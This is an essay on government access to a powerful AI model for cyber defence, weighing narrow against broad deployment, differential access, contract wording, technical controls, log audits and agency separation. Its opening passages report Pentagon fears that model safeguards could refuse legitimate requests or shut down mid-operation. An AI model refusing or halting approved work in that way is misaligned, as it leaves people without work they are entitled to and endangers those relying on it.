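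Companies should not choose a democratic government's missions. Fortune (2026) reports that after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether the raid had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic has described the inquiry as routine, but it alarmed Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who feared that a safeguard might stop the software during the next operation and endanger soldiers. The majority on the appeals court took the same fear seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

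The fear that a model will refuse legitimate government requests is reasonable, but it had little support from experience. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that nobody had claimed Anthropic's government model refused a request it should have accepted. But he sympathises with Anthropic, and the public might not hear of a failure on a classified network. Defenders also have reason to worry about refusals, because safeguards sometimes block legitimate defensive work. They need a model that works reliably on approved tasks.

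Narrow access doesn't require companies to set the limits. Congress could write them into law, or an agency could impose them on itself. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that NSPM-11 leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use, and that Congress should have that authority. A supplier would then have no more say over missions than a company that sells the government cars. But Congress is slow, and a law written for 2026 models could soon be out of date.

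### The case for narrow access

Most of the measured gains came from people with defined jobs. Mozilla's engineers repaired one browser, SecureBio's models sort flagged sequences, and the analysts in Microsoft's trial judged suspicious emails. None of these results came from giving a model to a whole military or intelligence workforce.

Supporters of broad deployment can reply that the comparison is unfair, because such deployment on classified networks is new and agencies rarely publish the results. That is a good reason to be cautious about claiming that it adds nothing. But those who want broader access should have to show what it adds, and the successes of small defensive teams, such as repairing flaws in Firefox, are not evidence of that or a reason to give a model to people who plan air strikes.

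Broad deployment should therefore be judged against narrow access rather than against no access. Suppose, with invented figures, that narrow access cuts each attack's chance of success by 20%, from 2% to 1.6%, and that broad deployment cuts it by 22%, to 1.56%, because it helps a few more defenders. Broad deployment looks excellent compared with no access, but it does net harm relative to narrow access if it raises the number of attempts by more than about 2.6%.

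In practice, broad deployment might add much more than two percentage points if narrow rules kept the model from the people who track the most dangerous attackers. But the table of functions suggests that an agency could fix that by adding one more team to the approved list.

Each added use also brings its own dangers, some of which have little to do with the number of users. For example, if a team that repairs government software shares its results with a team that breaks into foreign networks, the second team may want to keep secret a flaw that the first would have reported.

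The strongest reply is that rivals will not accept similar limits. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of a *New York Times* report, cites a former senior American official who thought giving up Mythos entirely would amount to unilateral disarmament. But narrow access would still allow some use of Mythos, so the official's point would apply more directly to a rule that kept the model from offensive teams while China's hackers used whatever they had.

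A government might reasonably reject such a rule for military reasons, but cyber defence and biosecurity do not require it to do so. Rejecting the rule would give it better offensive tools but add some danger of leaks, copying and hidden flaws. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much offence deters or disrupts attackers, and there is little public evidence on this.

### Differential access as a strategy

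Differential access is a way to decide how widely to share a model, based on the idea that developers should consider what defenders could do with a capability as well as how attackers could abuse it. It has three main approaches.

- Promote access: the developer makes the model widely available and actively helps defenders use it, for example with grants or ready-made tools. This suits capabilities that add little danger.
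- Manage access: the developer checks who its users are, controls which capabilities they get and gives priority to defenders who protect many others. A company that provides security for 500 hospitals would come before a single small business.
- Deny by default: only a few carefully checked defenders get the model, under close monitoring. This suits capabilities that would let an ordinary criminal attack like a powerful state.

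The choice also depends on whether the defenders can keep the model secure. A water utility may be extremely important but unable to secure a powerful hacking model. Under deny by default, a government team could run the model itself and offer test attacks to utilities as a service. Hundreds of organisations could then learn where they are weak, with only a few people using the model directly.

The access rules for a model should change over time. Mythos Preview started in April 2026 with a policy close to denying access by default. Once downloadable models catch up, as Anthropic's researchers thought they had by late September, a government can give the model to many more defenders at little extra risk.

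This addresses much of the case for broad deployment. An agency could restrict the newest model to a few defensive teams for roughly the first six months, then open it to more staff as open-weight models catch up. Some users would wait a few months, but the teams with the most urgent defensive work would have the model from the start. Some dangers would remain even with older models, because a flaw that an agency keeps secret is just as harmful if an old model found it, and old models can still be used to spy on citizens.

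In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the American government run its own version of this strategy. The White House would lead a task force of civilian and intelligence agencies to decide which defensive work matters most. Officials would then negotiate agreements with AI developers that cover current and future models, so that agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators would not have to start again with each release.

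They want a separate effort to find and fix flaws in government-written software, which commercial programmes such as Project Glasswing do not cover. They also want CISA and the NSA to lead trials of AI systems that test federal networks automatically. If the trials went well, CISA could offer the same tests to state governments and infrastructure operators.

The proposal would reach many organisations, but only for a limited set of purposes. This is a sensible combination, and it shows that narrow access can still be widespread. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also want agencies to use cheaper models where they can, because Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. A government could check about 25 agencies' networks with a cheaper model for the price of checking one with Mythos, and keep Mythos for the places where the cheaper model finds nothing.

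Their plan is less convincing on what happens to the results. They recognise that a list of flaws in federal networks needs protection from thieves, but they would put intelligence agencies on the task force without a rule against using defensive findings for attacks. A software company might accept the plan more readily if the agreements required the government to report any flaw a defensive team found.

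### Do limits hold in practice?

Contracts are the easiest limits to write, but how well they work depends on the wording. If a contract allows a model to be used only for "all lawful" purposes, the limit changes whenever the law does. A contract that names the forbidden uses is harder to interpret loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that American law on surveillance and autonomous weapons has wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of its own rules at any time. According to Scientific American, OpenAI added surveillance limits after a backlash to a Pentagon agreement that had originally lacked them.

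Carelessly worded contracts can also block defence. The NSA contract's clause against processing Americans' data would protect people from surveillance. But the same clause in CISA's contract could stop CISA from using the model to help an American hospital under attack, because the hospital's logs are full of Americans' data. To serve as a template, the clause would need an exception for data that victims hand over to get help.

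Enforcing a contract also requires someone who can detect a breach and act on it. On a classified network, the company may see very little. If it does find a breach, its natural response is to cut off access, which NSPM-11 tells agencies to prevent. The company could still sue or refuse to renew, but both would take months, and a company that repeatedly resisted could lose its other government contracts.

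Technical controls don't depend on anyone's goodwill, but they suit some tasks better than others. For network testing, the agency can restrict the model to connecting only to approved addresses. A public health team can have a tool that accepts sequencing data and returns a report, with no way to ask the model for anything else. Such tools also make a stolen login less useful.

Controls are much weaker for code scanning, because no filter can reliably distinguish users who plan to fix a flaw from those who plan to exploit it. The agency could automatically report every flaw it finds to the software's maker, which would leave less time for anyone to exploit the flaw in secret. Agencies that hold a model's weights can also remove technical controls, so someone outside the team using the model should control the settings.

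Audits can catch some of what the controls miss. Suppose an agency logs every session, and 1% of sessions break the rules. An auditor who reads 300 sessions at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the agency ran 10,000 sessions or a million. But if only one session in 100,000 breaks the rules, the chance falls to 0.3%. Random checks are good at revealing frequent misuse but will probably miss a single theft, so an agency also needs alarms that respond to unusual behaviour.

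The auditor also has to be independent. At the conference where he asked for all the models, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said people would always have to "double-, triple-check" that their use was legal, but he was describing checks inside the agency. NSPM-11 likewise relies on commanders and agency heads, with waivers reported to the White House. Horowitz argues that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect outside checks, and he wants Congress to watch closely. An inspector general with the right clearance could sample the logs and give Congress a classified report.

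Separating agencies is probably the most durable limit, because it changes what people want to do as well as what they are allowed to do. When Michael Hayden reorganised the NSA in 2000, he kept its attackers and defenders apart because he needed an organisation that "was, and was seen to be, committed to defense". Later directors integrated the two more closely, which gave defenders more knowledge of how attackers work but made the defenders harder for outsiders to trust.

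A separate agency such as CISA can still receive help from intelligence agencies. The NSA could use a model to read intercepted messages and warn CISA, while CISA used its own access to scan software and help victims of attacks. CISA doesn't break into foreign networks, so it has little reason to keep a software flaw secret. But if staff cuts leave CISA without the staff to use the model, the NSA will end up doing the work regardless of the rules.
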